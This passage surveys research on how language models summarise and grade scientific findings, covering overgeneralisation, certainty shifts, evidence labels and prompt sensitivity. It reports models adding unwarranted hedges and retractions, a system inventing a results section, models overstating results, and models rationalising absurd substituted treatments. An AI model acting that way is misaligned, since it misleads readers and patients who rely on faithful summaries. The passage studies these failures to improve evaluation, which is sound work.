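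With the plain request, GPT-3.5 Turbo broadened 23 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed nine, a net increase of 14, or 7%. With the accuracy request, it broadened 33 and narrowed two, a net increase of 31, or 15.5%. The second net increase was larger by 17 summaries, ten from more broadening and seven from less narrowing. Most of the change was in the medical abstracts, where the net increase went from 14% to 26%. Of the other 100 abstracts, 88 already contained a broad claim, so a yes-or-no code could record little further broadening.

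Nobody has established why the request backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with "ironic rebound" in people, who tend to think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they present this as a guess and the study doesn't test it. Another possible explanation is length. If the accuracy prompt produced longer, more detailed summaries, each would contain more claims about results, and a single broad claim was enough for the label. The regressions accounted for the model, the temperature and the test round, but not for length. The summaries are public, so someone could check this. Neither explanation accounts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which moved in the opposite direction. The study also used only one wording, so it is unclear how far the result applies to other requests for accuracy.

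The odds of a broad claim were also 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, so Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a low temperature for important summaries.

### What newer models do

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a related change, whether a rewrite sounds more or less certain than its source. They had five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, then used GPT-5.4 mini to compare each rewrite with the original. The 129 human annotators agreed poorly on such comparisons (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25), but the grader followed their average judgement more closely than a typical annotator did. The overall rates are therefore more trustworthy than any single label.

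Paraphrasing alone changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model. This complicates studies that use a rephrased text as a control, a design discussed in a later section. Rewriting the sentences in newspaper style changed the certainty of 44% to 75%. Simplifying radiology sentences for patients changed the certainty of 13% to 27%, and for four of the five models that was less than paraphrasing the same sentences. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Errors can also build up over several rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

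Larger models did not solve the problem, and some weakened claims more often than they strengthened them. In the newspaper task, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46% of sentences, raising it in 15% and lowering it in about twice as many.

Later GPT models go further in that direction. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, models from GPT-5.5 on often added qualifications with no basis in the text they were given. GPT-6 Astra also retracted about 8% of the original claims. A prompt that asked only for scientific accuracy had much the same effect, but the models added no such qualifications when asked to polish the language.

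Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions. Both judged 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. Both students judged 36 of 60 qualifications from three models redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong.

Asking for accuracy made 2025 models broaden the claims in medical abstracts and made 2026 models hedge computer science paragraphs. The tasks differ too much to conclude that the original effect has reversed. But a team can't assume that the word "accurate" in a prompt is harmless, or predict its effect from how older models behaved.

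Other instructions have worked somewhat better. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate, much like the request that backfired in 2025. The share of paraphrases that were more certain than their source fell slightly, from 26.7% to 24.6%. This is some evidence against the idea that a "do not" instruction backfires by itself. An explicit instruction to preserve certainty lowered the share to 19.4% and made increases and decreases about equally common, but about 40% of the paraphrases still differed from their source in certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest telling models to report results in the past tense, but did not test this.

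The advice on temperature has not held up as a general rule. Belem and colleagues found more distortion in every model at a temperature of zero, mostly towards greater certainty. Both results could be right, because one study counted broad claims in summaries and the other compared the certainty of single sentences.

### Whether a broader claim is a mistake

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from an abstract's wording, which are not necessarily exaggerations. He points out that abstracts in elite medical journals and expert summaries for clinicians are unusually cautious. Readers expect a summary to do some interpreting, and researchers generalise in their own discussion sections. He also ran the three prompts on the study's own text with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broad claims did not reliably appear. He calls this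 test anecdotal, and because it used only one article, it can't count as a replication.

The objection holds for some of the published examples. One abstract said that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, compared with no surgery. DeepSeek wrote "is associated" but kept the population and the comparison, and few readers would feel misled. Llama 3.3's summary of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide was worse. The original reported that two doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people, with no effect on body mass index. The summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The coding treats both cases the same. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that they did not judge whether the broader claims were warranted, but they argue that someone who asks for a summary of a text should get the claims it makes.

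Readers notice the difference in wording. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (*Generics in science communication*, 2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek to rate findings in several wordings. Past-tense versions scored modestly but clearly lower than generic ones, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale of how widely a finding applies. Asked how best to report a result, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, which may help explain why generic claims appear in its summaries.

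In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open-weight model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, including in medicine, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. If those ratings are sound, even a summary that matches a medical abstract exactly may overstate the study, and a summary that makes broader claims than the abstract will overstate it more.

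The dispute matters less for the invented study of simplified abstracts than for readers, because broader wording may be labelled "supports" more often even if every broader claim is defensible.

### Where experts rated models as highly as people

Task 1 of the PLABA competition, whose term-finding task the previous section described, required systems to rewrite biomedical abstracts sentence by sentence for the public. In 2023 the organisers collected four human rewrites of each of the 400 test abstracts, and in a second round of judging, science-writing experts rated these alongside the systems' output. For 40 abstracts they rated the simplicity of every sentence. They rated completeness (how much of the source survives) and faithfulness (whether the rewrite's points match the source) for three important sentences per abstract. Here are the results on a scale of 0 to 100.

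| Version | Completeness | Faithfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system, based on GPT-3.5 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 91.5 |
| Average of the four human versions | 96.2 | 96.3 | 93.6 |
| Most accurate human version | 99.2 | 99.2 | 89.6 |
| Simplest human version | 92.7 | 93.2 | 97.3 |

The best system, one of the organisers' own, matched the average human version on accuracy but was slightly less simple. The simplest human version was also the least accurate, which shows how hard it is to achieve both.

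The system's small lead on accuracy means little. Its accuracy score, the average of completeness and faithfulness, was 1.4 points above the human average. But the same system's score had risen by 2.8 points between the first round and the second, which used different groups of experts. On three doubly rated abstracts, the experts agreed well about completeness and faithfulness (alphas of 0.88 and 0.81) but poorly about whether sentences were simple enough (0.17).

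High averages can also hide serious errors. The same GPT-3.5 system received one abstract a sentence at a time. One sentence said only that 308 women had a check-up a month after giving birth, but the system added a made-up results section in which 61.4% of them had neck and shoulder pain. Ondov and colleagues did not search all the output for such cases, so their frequency is unknown. In *Faithful by Design*, a 2026 study of trial summaries for different audiences, the main failure was claims with no basis in the trial record. The summaries averaged 1.55 on this measure, on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). A single annotator scored all 51 outputs, so the figure is only a rough guide.

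In 2024 the experts rated all 400 new abstracts for each of 19 entries, this time without human versions to compare. The most accurate entry scored 97.7 for accuracy but 48.8 for simplicity, so a team choosing on accuracy alone would have picked a system whose text experts did not find easy to read. The best entry overall, built on GPT-4o, scored 93.1 for accuracy and 92.3 for simplicity, but only 81.2 for completeness.

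### What automatic scores cannot detect

Expert ratings are expensive, so many studies score texts with formulas instead. ROUGE, BLEU and SARI count the words and phrases that a new text shares with a human-written version, and SARI also takes the source into account. In PLABA these scores matched the expert ratings poorly, even with four human versions of each abstract for comparison. The GPT-3.5 system that the experts liked best scored 29 on BLEU, while a Llama 2 model trained on human simplifications, which the experts rated lower overall, scored 62. One team in the 2024 competition described its entry as "high sari score but mediocre quality sentences".

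A small example shows why. Suppose the human version reads "The drug did not lower the risk of stroke." A system that drops "not" keeps eight of the nine words and scores 0.94 on the simplest form of ROUGE, an F1 score for shared words. A system that writes "People taking the drug had no fewer strokes" keeps the meaning but shares only "the" and "drug", and scores 0.24. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms count as similar, and Ondov and colleagues found that it followed the experts' ratings much better. But dropping "not" or "may" changes the similarity only a little, and they warn that a small change in similarity can greatly alter the message for a patient.

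Readability formulas never look at the source at all. Flesch reading ease, one of the most common, uses only the lengths of sentences and words:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A higher score means the text is easier to read. The stroke sentence scores 103.7 with "not" and 103.5 without it. Cutting a confidence interval or a comparison group shortens the sentence, which tends to raise the score.

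The formulas can disagree about which text is easier. In the comparison by Githinji and colleagues, Flesch reading ease rated the models' versions easier than the human ones. The Dale-Chall formula, which penalises words missing from a list of familiar ones, put the human versions at about a ninth-grade reading level and the models' at twelfth grade. Mistral and the human writers both had a BERTScore of 0.91, which Githinji and colleagues interpret as human-level preservation of the content. But two sets of texts can have the same average BERTScore and differ in how often they drop a hedge or a comparison, so someone has to check the claims against the source.

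## Judging which way the evidence points

In the invented study of simplified abstracts, the grader has four labels for the direction of the evidence, and uses "unsettled" for all undecided evidence. Evidence can be undecided because results conflict or because there is too little of it, so a fuller codebook splits "unsettled" into two labels. Here are the resulting five labels for the claim "the drug prevents relapse".

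| Label | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | The result goes the way the claim says | A third fewer relapses on the drug |
| Contradicts | The result goes the other way | More relapses on the drug |
| No difference | The result is precise enough to rule out an effect that matters | Nearly equal relapse rates in a trial of 20,000 people |
| Mixed | Substantial results on both sides | Fewer relapses in adults, more in adolescents |
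| Insufficient | Too few or too imprecise data to tell | Two relapses in a trial of 30 people |

Equal relapse rates in a very large trial also mean that the claim is wrong, and a coder whose only options are "supports" and "refutes" would put that trial under "refutes". Counts of contradicting studies are therefore not comparable between projects that classify such null results differently.

### "No significant difference" and "no effect"

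Suppose 24 of 200 people taking the drug relapse, compared with 32 of 200 taking a placebo. The risk ratio, the relapse rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo, is 12% / 16% = 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 1.23 and a *p*-value of 0.25. The abstract reports that relapse rates "did not differ significantly". The right label is "insufficient", because the data are compatible both with a drug that more than halves relapses and with one that raises them by almost a quarter.

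Now suppose each group has 10,000 people, and 1,400 relapse in the first group and 1,410 in the second. The risk ratio is 0.99, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.06. The abstract can contain the same sentence, yet this trial nearly rules out any change in risk larger than about 7%. If the team has decided beforehand that changes under 10% don't matter, the label is "no difference". Both trials have *p*-values above 0.05, so only the interval distinguishes them.

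*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls confusing *p* > 0.05 with "no effect" the most dangerous error in reading trials. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) cites research that found this error in the abstracts of three leading psychology journals. Of 137 negative statements, only 18% correctly reported a mere lack of significance, while 23% inferred that the effect was absent in the population and 48% described an absence of difference in the sample.

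A grader will therefore meet many abstracts whose authors have already turned "insufficient" into "no effect". The codebook has to specify whether the label records the authors' conclusion or the result their numbers support. This matters for the invented study because a plain-language version that reads "the drug did not prevent relapse" omits the interval. A grader that uses the numbers can tell the two trials apart in the original abstracts but not in the simplified ones.

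Models also tend to treat missing support as refutation. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 406 molecular biology claims, each with one reference abstract chosen by an expert. Its verdicts matched labels derived from curated databases for only 60.3% of the claims, and it answered "refute" too often because it took a failure to find explicit support as refutation. The labels describe the wider literature, so some mismatches may be accurate readings of an unhelpful abstract. Even so, a study that uses a model to count contradictions could overcount them.

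### Choosing a side when the evidence conflicts

A grader can't report a conflict if no label allows it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, first offered a panel of three older models the labels "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". By majority vote, the panel chose a side on 89% of the claims whose evidence conflicted. When the prompt added the label "conflicting", the figure fell to 19%. The new prompt also argued for the new label and gave three worked examples of it, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the extra label. With the new prompt, the panel also wrongly labeled 17% of one-sided evidence "conflicting".

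Xu then tested four newer graders on 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence that human annotators had gathered from the web. These are general fact-checking claims, such as "face masks cause hypoxia", rather than research findings. Of the 285, 150 have the dataset label "conflicting". The evidence on masks, for example, includes a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. The graders received all the evidence, so they could not have missed one side through a poor search.

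All four graders still chose a side on many of the 150 claims. In a second version of the test, each grader listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with that list available.

| Grader | Chose a side | Chose a side after listing | Cases where its own list had opposing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
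| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

When GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side, they had usually just written down evidence against it, typically two items. Xu also asked the graders, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and to quote an example of each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had originally chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On one-sided evidence they had labelled correctly, they reported a conflict in only 8% and 12% of cases, respectively. The other two models failed the checks Xu had set in advance for this question, so their answers can't be interpreted.

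Xu concludes that these two models can recognise a conflict without letting it change the verdict. But they may be doing what a careful fact-checker would do, listing a weak counterargument and then rightly discounting it. Whether the graders were wrong to discount it depends on the dataset's "conflicting" labels, which nobody has confirmed. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims under one written rubric, one picked three as truly conflicting and the other picked two, with none in common. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as rates of disagreement with one dataset.

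These figures may even be low for a typical prompt, because Xu's instructions told the graders not to label mixed evidence "refutes". With a neutral description of the same four labels, all four graders chose a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. The next section covers how much such wording matters in general.

The obvious remedies did little in Xu's tests. Majority voting can hide a conflict. In 13 of the 27 cases where the older panel chose a side, one of its three members had declined to but was outvoted. Filtering by confidence also failed, because the panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly chose a side and 0.93 when it chose one correctly. Listing the evidence first made three of the four newer graders less likely to choose a side wrongly. For GPT-5.6 Terra, however, it removed 17 of these errors but added 11 false reports of conflict among 100 one-sided claims,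 which suggests that the model had mostly become more likely to report a conflict, whether or not one existed.

The graders had similar trouble when evidence was missing, choosing a side on 9% to 29% of the 35 claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence". A better search might find missing evidence, but it won't fix a grader that ignores half of the evidence it already has.

### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

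Answering many medical questions requires reading several trials together. In a systematic review, experts search for all the relevant studies, assess their quality and draw a conclusion from the combined evidence. Reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit organisation, are among the most respected. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) turned 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions about whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. They gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion and asked them to choose "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

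The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions. Across all the models, recall was best for "higher" and "lower", somewhat worse for "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst for "uncertain effect". The models often gave a plausible, definite answer where the reviewers had declined to give one.

DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions when every study pointed to the reviewers' answer, and on 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models accept weak studies at face value, where experts would be sceptical. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because they decided where each study pointed by having DeepSeek V3 itself answer the question from that study alone. If a question rests on one study, this amounts to giving the same model the same test twice. The pattern persisted when a second prompt told the models to consider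 each study's design and grade its evidence, which is better support for their reading.

Those models are now old, and Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) set newer ones a harder task in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* They took 268 Cochrane reviews published after the main models' training data ended and turned each review's objectives into a question. The systems had to search the web, with the Cochrane reviews filtered out, and write a paragraph-long conclusion. GPT-5.4 mini graded each conclusion by comparing it with the review one fact at a time. The best system in the main test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 0.34, and the later GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.41. A copy of the reviewers' conclusions scored 0.95.

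Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of the conclusions contradicted the review at least once. Common failures included reversing a treatment's effect and misjudging how certain the evidence was. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of the systems at work and found errors in combining the evidence in 18 and in finding or selecting it in six. Some systems overstated evidence that was "very uncertain".

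The contradiction rates need some caution, because a grader also produced them. Two doctors who labelled facts as supported, contradicted or neither agreed with each other on 69% of them, and the grader agreed with the doctors about as often. Rates of "at least one" error also magnify small grading mistakes. If each conclusion contains 20 facts and the grader wrongly marks 3% of facts as contradicted, 46% of sound conclusions would appear to contain a contradiction (1 − 0.97²⁰). The low F1 scores are harder to attribute to grader error. Even so, a system that searches the web and writes a paragraph has many more chances to go wrong than a grader that labels one abstract.

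### When the text conflicts with what the model believes

What a model learned in training may conflict with the abstract it is grading. If its training data indicated that a drug works, it might label an unclear abstract as supporting that conclusion.

To separate the two influences, *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) took 203 of Polzak and colleagues' questions and replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trial reports. The replacement was a made-up word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin. These substitutions produced 809 altered items and left everything else in the reports the same. Nine models could choose between "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain".

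Without the trial reports, the models answered "uncertain" fairly often, so they could to some extent recognise that the false treatments were implausible. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the original treatment. A prompt that encouraged scepticism changed little. Even with that prompt, swapping in the false treatment raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Some models generated explanations that made the false treatment seem plausible, such as that the SIM card in one trial might be "a type of flat, possibly absorbable or minimal space-occupying material".

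Mo and colleagues are mainly worried about safety, since a patient who asks about heroin should not get a calm summary of its benefits. In a grader, the same behaviour is closer to a strength, because the grader's task under the codebook is to judge what the text reports, and a fabricated trial in which bowling balls lower blood pressure does support the claim that they do. But the grader won't detect a fraudulent or garbled study, so someone else has to check whether the evidence is credible.

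Mo and colleagues left out the questions that the Cochrane reviewers had judged uncertain, so the experiment covers only texts with a clear answer. A model may still fall back on its own knowledge when an abstract is vague. Models can verify some claims without looking anything up. Ai and colleagues removed all such claims from three of their five sets, so that a correct verdict would have to come from the literature.

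In the invented study, the grader's memory could hide the effect of simplification. If a simplified abstract has lost its main result but names a famous drug, the grader could fill in the result from memory and label both versions "supports". To check for this, the team could adapt the substitution method by replacing the drug's name with a made-up word in a sample of texts and running the grader again. If a label changes more often than it does between ordinary repeat runs, it depended on the name.

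### Direction is easier than strength

The clearest success comes from genetics. Laboratories test whether a genetic variant damages the function of a gene, and experts at ClinGen, a public database, use these experiments to decide whether the variant causes disease. In *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, Saadat and Fellay (2026) gave two OpenAI models 466 pairs of a variant and a full paper about it. The models first had to find the variant in the paper, and failed for 26% to 30% of the pairs. They then judged whether the experiments showed damage, showed no damage, or were "not clear".

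The reasoning model o4-mini gave a definite answer for 92% of the variants it had found, and 96% of those answers matched the experts' direction. The older GPT-4o mini answered almost every time, and its F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.98 for o4-mini. But it labelled most of the harmless variants as damaging. Its specificity, the share of harmless results labelled correctly, was only 0.37, compared with 0.83 for o4-mini. These errors barely lowered its F1 score because most of the variants in the test were damaging.

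Both models did poorly at grading the strength of the evidence. ClinGen's experts grade it as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, and the models picked the right grade in only 34% to 36% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. Saadat and Fellay point out that strength depends on how well the laboratory had validated its test, which papers often leave implicit or put in figures, tables and supplements.

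In a larger study, models judged strength even less well. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports that 22 open-weight models did no better than chance when they graded the evidence behind thousands of clinical claims on four levels. The test was hard because the models saw only a single sentence, without the study behind it, and the "correct" grade for most claims came from ranking trials by an automatic risk-of-bias score. A classifier that used the models' internal activations did better than their stated answers, but it relied largely on the wording of the claims. At the least, a one-sentence finding gives any grader a poor basis for judging how strong the evidence is.

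Current commercial models show the same split between direction and strength when given the data. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on biological hypotheses, such as that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The models then received up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated how probable the hypothesis was. On average, their estimates rose after supporting results, fell after refuting ones and moved little after inconclusive ones.

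Both models changed their odds too much. Igoe and colleagues measured how much the actual log odds that a hypothesis was true changed for each unit of change in a model's stated log odds. A value of 1 means that the model changes its odds by the right amount, and both models scored below 1. At a value of 0.5, for example, a model that moves from 50% to 80% has quadrupled its odds when it should have doubled them, to 67%. The models ranked hypotheses fairly well, placing a random true hypothesis above a random false one about 75% of the time. But as forecasts, their percentages were no more accurate than answering 50% every time.

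On this evidence, a team can expect a capable model to tell "supports" from "contradicts" when a text reports one explicit result, provided the team checks the rarer direction separately. It can't expect the model to be as reliable on "no difference", "mixed" or "insufficient", or on any grade of strength. For these, the team may do better to ask the model for less judgement. The model could copy the risk ratio and its interval from each text, and a fixed rule, such as the 10% margin in the relapse example, could then assign the label. If the simplified version has lost the interval, the rule would return "not reported", and the team would know that the simplification had removed it.

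## How much the wording of a prompt changes the answers

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's output caused by wording, format or order that should not matter. In published experiments, such differences changed anywhere from almost none to more than half of the labels, depending on the model, the task and how much the prompt explained. Xu's graders chose a side on conflicting evidence far more often when a neutral description of the four labels replaced a warning about mixed evidence, but that rewrite removed an instruction, so there was a reason for the labels to change.

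### Sources of variation and how to measure them

The table lists what can differ between two attempts to label the same texts, using the grader from the invented study of simplified abstracts.

| What changes | Example | Simple measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only the run | The same prompt twice | Flip rate between runs |
| Paraphrase | "Does the abstract support the claim?" becomes "Does the claim find support in the abstract?" | Inter-prompt reliability |
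| Output format | A score from 0 to 100, or a label with an explanation, replaces a bare label | Shift in label share |
| Order | "Supports" moves from first to last in the list of labels | Flip rate after reversing the list |
| Framing | "Does the abstract fail to support the claim?" | Share of contradictory answer pairs |
| Batching | Six abstracts in one request instead of one | Flip rate and shift in label share |
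| Model | Another company's model, or a newer version | Agreement between models |

The flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes. The shift in label share is the change in how many texts carry a given label, in percentage points. For inter-prompt reliability, Liu uses the pairwise agreement rate:

Agreement of prompts *i* and *j* = texts that both label the same / all texts

The average over all pairs of prompts gives one figure for the whole set. For a single pair, the figure is one minus the flip rate.

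Suppose the grader labels ten abstracts with three wordings of the same prompt, A, B and C, and the team runs A twice. The labels are S for "supports", U for "unsettled" and N for "no effect".

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Share of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first run | S | S | S | S | S | U | U | U | N | N | 50% |
| A, second run | S | S | S | S | S | U | U | S | N | N | 60% |
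| B | S | S | S | U | U | S | S | U | N | N | 50% |
| C | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | U | U | N | 70% |

The two runs of wording A differ on one abstract, a flip rate of 10%. Wording B differs from the first run of A on four abstracts, but the share labeled "supports" stays at 50% because two abstracts lose the label and two gain it. Wording C differs from A on only three abstracts but raises the share by 20 points. The three pairs of wordings agree on 60%, 70% and 70% of the abstracts, so the average agreement, or inter-prompt reliability, is 0.67, compared with 0.9 for the two runs of A.

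A team that looked only at totals would think that B made no difference. The team also needs the repeat run, because some labels would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. A real test needs far more than ten texts, since with ten, each label accounts for ten percentage points.

### The same question in other words

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* tested rewordings of a prompt on one pair of business descriptions. The model had to choose which business was more likely to succeed from an investor's viewpoint, and each version ran 20 times. Replacing words with synonyms changed the model's preference by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Turning verbs into nouns changed it by 16.5 points. A version with restructured clauses differed from the others by 8 to 28 points.

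Twenty-eight points is a lot for a change in wording that keeps the meaning. But we can't infer from only one pair of descriptions how many labels would change in a collection of texts, because that depends on how many of the texts are borderline.

For each of two tasks, Liu wrote ten formal and ten conversational prompts and ran them on GPT-4o mini and the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. The first task was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a number or a location. GPT-4o mini got between 55% and 81% of them right, depending on the prompt, and Llama between 39% and 76%. GPT-4o mini's best prompt began "Examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer", and its worst began "If someone asks the following question, what kind of answer are they expecting". On average, GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different prompts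 for 71% of the questions.

In the second task, the models rated the truth of 1,200 political claims on a six-step scale. Liu calls this task knowledge-anchored, because the answer depends on facts outside the text, and concludes that wording matters much less here. Across the 20 prompts, GPT-4o mini's average score stayed between 0.755 and 0.770. But the score gives partial credit, so a rating one step from the truth still earns 0.8. When Liu counted only exact matches, the models were right about 30% of the time, and pairs of prompts agreed on only 46% to 71% of the claims.

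Liu's argument for stability also relies on the low standard deviation of these agreement rates, but this only means that the answers differed about equally often for each pair of prompts. The experiment is good evidence that wording can matter in interpretive tasks, but weak evidence that it doesn't matter in factual ones.

Liu proposes running several wordings of a prompt and taking the majority label. Agreement for GPT-4o mini rose from 0.71 to almost 0.9 with five prompts per vote, and to 0.95 with ten. Part of this gain may come from overlap, because two groups of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts usually share several. Majority voting also doesn't correct errors that most of the prompts share.

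### Why a temperature of zero does not help

Liu ran every prompt at a temperature of zero, but the labels still depended on the wording. Rewording a prompt changes the model's scores for the possible next tokens, and temperature only rescales those scores.

When a text is borderline, lowering the temperature to zero can turn a small difference between prompts into a complete reversal. Suppose that for one abstract, wording A gives "supports" a probability of 0.55 and "unsettled" 0.45, and wording B gives the reverse. At a temperature of 1, a hundred runs yield about 55 "supports" with A and 45 with B. At a temperature of zero, A yields "supports" every time and B yields "unsettled" every time, so each prompt has perfect repeat reliability even though the two never agree.

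A model can therefore have high repeat reliability however sensitive it is to prompt wording. High repeat reliability can also hide how uncertain a label is. In the strategy study, GPT-4o received an identical prompt 100 times, and its probability of choosing business A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, even at a temperature of zero. All of these values are above 0.5, so a team that recorded only the most likely label would have seen "A" 100 times.

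### Asking the opposite question

A question and its negation should get opposite answers. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 14 graders such pairs of questions, for example asking whether a text was toxic and then whether it was non-toxic. The other tasks were to judge whether an answer was true, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a response gave usable guidance towards a prohibited goal. Here are the percentages of pairs that five of the graders answered inconsistently.

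| Grader | Truth | Prohibited guidance | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 |

Random yes-or-no answers would contradict each other half the time. The smallest Llama model contradicted itself more often than that because it often gave the same answer to two questions that should get opposite answers. Qwen 2.5 14B did about as well as GPT-5 on grammar but failed badly on toxicity, so a grader that passes this test on one task still needs to be tested on the next.

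This test needs no expert labels. When two answers contradict each other, exactly one is wrong, so GPT-5's 5.8% of contradictory pairs means at least 2.9% of its answers were wrong. The true figure is higher if both answers were wrong in any of the other pairs. Some of the contradictions may come from ordinary variation between runs.

OpenAI's models also erred more towards "no" and the Llama models towards "yes", although the lean was small in the larger models, at 1.4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 2.4 for Llama 3.3 70B. A lean like this would slightly raise or lower the count of supporting abstracts, depending on whether the prompt made "yes" or "no" the answer that indicated support.

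### Explanations, scores and batches

Researchers often ask a grader to explain each label so they can check its reasoning. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Prompt?*, found that this request alone can change the distribution of labels. An earlier version of the study, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024), gives the details for three older models. The team combined four features of a prompt, for up to 16 prompts per task: whether it defined the labels, whether it asked for an explanation, whether it asked for a label or numerical scores, and whether it was long or short.

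The largest shift came when ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, sorted 2,210 movie reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive. Asking it to explain its answers raised the share it called neutral from 20% to 54%, while human raters had put about 18% in that category. Accuracy fell from 46% to 36%. On another task, judging whether one tweet supported or denied the rumour in another, the same request raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 60% to 64%.

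Nobody knows why the neutral share rose so much. An explanation lets the model mention both good and bad points before or after the label, which might favour the neutral label, but the experiment didn't test this. "Unsettled" is a similar middle label in the invented study's codebook. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so a team would need to test whether its own grader shows the same effect.

Asking for scores lowered accuracy more consistently. When ChatGPT had to give a probability for each label instead of naming one, its accuracy fell on all four tasks, by 5 points for toxicity and by 16 for the rumour tweets. The published version adds GPT-4o and reports lower accuracy with scores for all four models. Including definitions in the prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 53% to 68% when it classified how news headlines framed their subject.

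Other features of a task can matter even if its instructions stay the same. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions fixed and changed three things:

- the model answered the two questions together, in either order, or in separate requests
- each request contained one tweet or six
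- the model gave only labels, or labels with a confidence score

Each of the 12 task designs ran three times at a temperature of 1. Repeated runs of the same design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91. Agreement was lower when the same model ran different designs, with a median kappa of 0.76.

Putting six tweets in one prompt lowered the share labelled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. It raised the share labelled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. Question order mattered somewhat less. When the models answered both questions together, the share labelled hate speech was about 3 points higher if the offensive-language question came first. Asking the models how confident they were in their labels also changed the labels, raising the share labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

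The choice of model made an even bigger difference for hate speech. GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, and GPT-4o mini labeled 39.8%. Across all combinations of model and design, the figure ranged from 14.5% to 53%.

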